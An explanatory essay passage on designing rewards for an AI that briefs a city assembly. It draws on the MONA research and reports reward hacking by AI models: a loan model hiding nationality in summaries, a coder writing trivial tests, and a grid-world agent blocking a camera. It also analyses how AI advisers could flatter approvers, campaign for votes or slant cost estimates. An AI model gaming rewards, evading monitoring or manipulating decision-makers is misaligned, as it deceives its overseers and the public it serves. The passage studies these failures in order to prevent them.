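The overseer must set the reward before seeing the outcome. For the assembly, somebody reads the briefing before the vote and judges whether it will help members decide. The reward doesn't use the result of any later vote, and the designers don't need to forecast one.

In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA didn't use nationality. It did about as well as anyone could without that information, while the ordinarily trained model did better by cheating. In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a computer program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. Under MONA its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests. In the third, set in a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a box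 into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent pushed one box in without blocking the camera.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a trial run. A frozen copy of the decision-making model read the summary, and the quality of its decision became the approval. The summarising model soon learned to convey nationality through its tone again. Likewise, if designers show a briefing to a simulated assembly and approve of it when the simulated city does well, the AI will learn to campaign. The path-specific objective also uses a simulation, but it replaces the vote inside that simulation.

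MONA also has a drawback, because the overseer can't use approval to reward a brilliant plan they don't understand. In early 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

They also prove that the agent keeps an incentive to influence whoever approves of its actions. The method doesn't solve sycophancy, because a flattering answer needs only one step to earn its reward. This becomes a serious problem in the assembly if the members do the approving. Suppose that members who come to favour the barrier approve of the briefing 90% of the time, and members who oppose it do so 50% of the time. A neutral briefing that leaves half the members in favour then gets 70% approval, and a persuasive one that leaves 80% in favour gets 82%. The reward doesn't include the vote or the barrier, but the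 AI still learns to win votes because people tend to like a briefing that has convinced them.

Asking for members' approval only after they have seen the results may reduce flattery. *MONA* discusses a similar proposal by Liang and colleagues, in which raters see simulated consequences before judging. But if members have seen the real results, their approval will depend on whether the barrier went ahead and turned out well, so the reward will again depend on the result of the vote.

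The city could ask people who don't vote on the barrier, such as its clerks or a panel of residents, to judge the briefings, but they may have views of their own. A clerk who wants the barrier will approve of a briefing that is likely to win it, and the AI will learn to follow the clerk's politics instead of the designers' table. To limit this, the city could require approval from both known supporters and known opponents of the project, much as Community Notes does. It should also ask them whether the briefing answers members' questions fairly, rather than whether it will work.

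Farquhar, Varma and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by safety. The safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the job themselves. The option they expect to suit most cases is to predict how useful the action will be without seeing what the AI does next. They are more wary of using a better predictor, such as a betting market. Traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward and bet accordingly, without telling anyone about the problem. A market in the success of the AI's briefings would reward campaigning for the same reason.

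### Separating the adviser from the engineer

In the example so far, one AI both briefs the members and builds the barrier. The city could give these jobs to two systems, an adviser and an executor. It would reward the adviser for accurate forecasts or approved briefings, and never for what gets built. The executor would take the result of the vote as given, and the city would reward it for carrying that result out well.

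If the adviser and the executor both do their jobs, the city does better than it ever did with the single AI. The adviser reports truthfully, so the assembly builds the barrier only when the river will rise. The executor does the better engineering, which makes that barrier worth 18 instead of 16. The city averages $0.5 \times 18 + 0.5 \times 8 = 13$, compared with 8 for the single AI under the path-specific objective. Part of the gain comes from having two systems, since the single AI had spare effort for only one improvement.

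An executor that starts work after the vote needs no default for that vote. But it can't order steel or drill test holes in advance, and its work can still affect the next vote, as the promenade did. If it does anything before members vote, the designers have to hold the vote at its default when they score that work.

The executor could also influence members' votes through the adviser. The adviser needs an estimate of what the barrier will cost, and the executor is likely to know best. If the executor's reward averages 12 after a yes and 4 after a no, it gains from giving a low estimate, which an honest adviser will pass on. Scoring the estimate for accuracy only partly helps, because if the assembly rejects the barrier, nobody finds out what it would have cost. The city could get its estimates from an independent surveyor instead.

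Shared rewards would undo the separation. Suppose the adviser gets its accuracy score plus a share $s$ of the executor's reward, and the table again contains the mistaken bonus, so the executor's reward is 10 with a barrier and 8 without one. Suppose also that the adviser has conclusive evidence that the river will stay low. If the chance of a yes equals the adviser's forecast $f$ of a flood, that forecast gains the adviser $2sf$ through the vote and loses it $f^2$ in accuracy, so its best forecast is $f = s$. With a 10% share it reports a 10% chance of a flood, and with a 50% share it reports 50%. Any positive share gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate, because a quadratic score barely penalizes small exaggerations.

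Training the adviser and the executor together can make matters worse. In the loan experiment, the summarising step resembles an adviser and the deciding step an executor, and ordinary training let the reward for the decision shape the summary. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested the model with a frozen decision-maker and found that it first learned a trick that needed little coordination between the steps, and later in training a better trick that needed more. Using separate systems wouldn't have been enough to prevent the first trick, because a summariser can steer a decision-maker that never changes, so the adviser's reward also has to leave out the consequences of the decision.

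Developers could accidentally restore the link by choosing between versions of the adviser based on the cities' actual results. A company might also use one model as both adviser and executor, with different instructions for each job. Habits the model learns as an executor, such as treating a finished barrier as success, could then carry over into its briefings. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues similarly point out that MONA removes a reward for scheming but can't guarantee that a model's general character won't lead it to scheme anyway.

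### Comparing the four designs

| Design | What it credits | What the designers must observe | Manipulation that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | Forecasts that match events | Events that the vote doesn't affect, or the true chance of each result | Exaggeration about options that the city is unlikely to choose |
| Partial cut | Good results of votes that follow from true reports | Which statements are true, and how each one changes members' beliefs | Silence, selection and tone |
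| Approval in advance | Briefings that approvers expect to be useful | The approvers' judgement | Flattering or persuading the approvers, or serving their politics |
| Separate adviser and executor | Advice by one of the other standards, and good work after the vote | Each system's own performance | Slanted estimates from the executor, and whatever the adviser's own score leaves open |

The designs also differ in how they treat information that nobody asked for. Suppose the AI notices a crack in an old levee. An accuracy score doesn't reward it for reporting the crack, because no one requested a forecast about the levee. The partial cut rewards the report only if the designers' table counts the resulting vote as an improvement. Approvers can reward the report as soon as they read it, but they can't penalize the AI for omitting a crack they don't know about. A city could therefore score the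 adviser's river forecasts for accuracy, have supporters and opponents of the barrier approve the rest of the briefing, and have its own inspectors check the levees occasionally.
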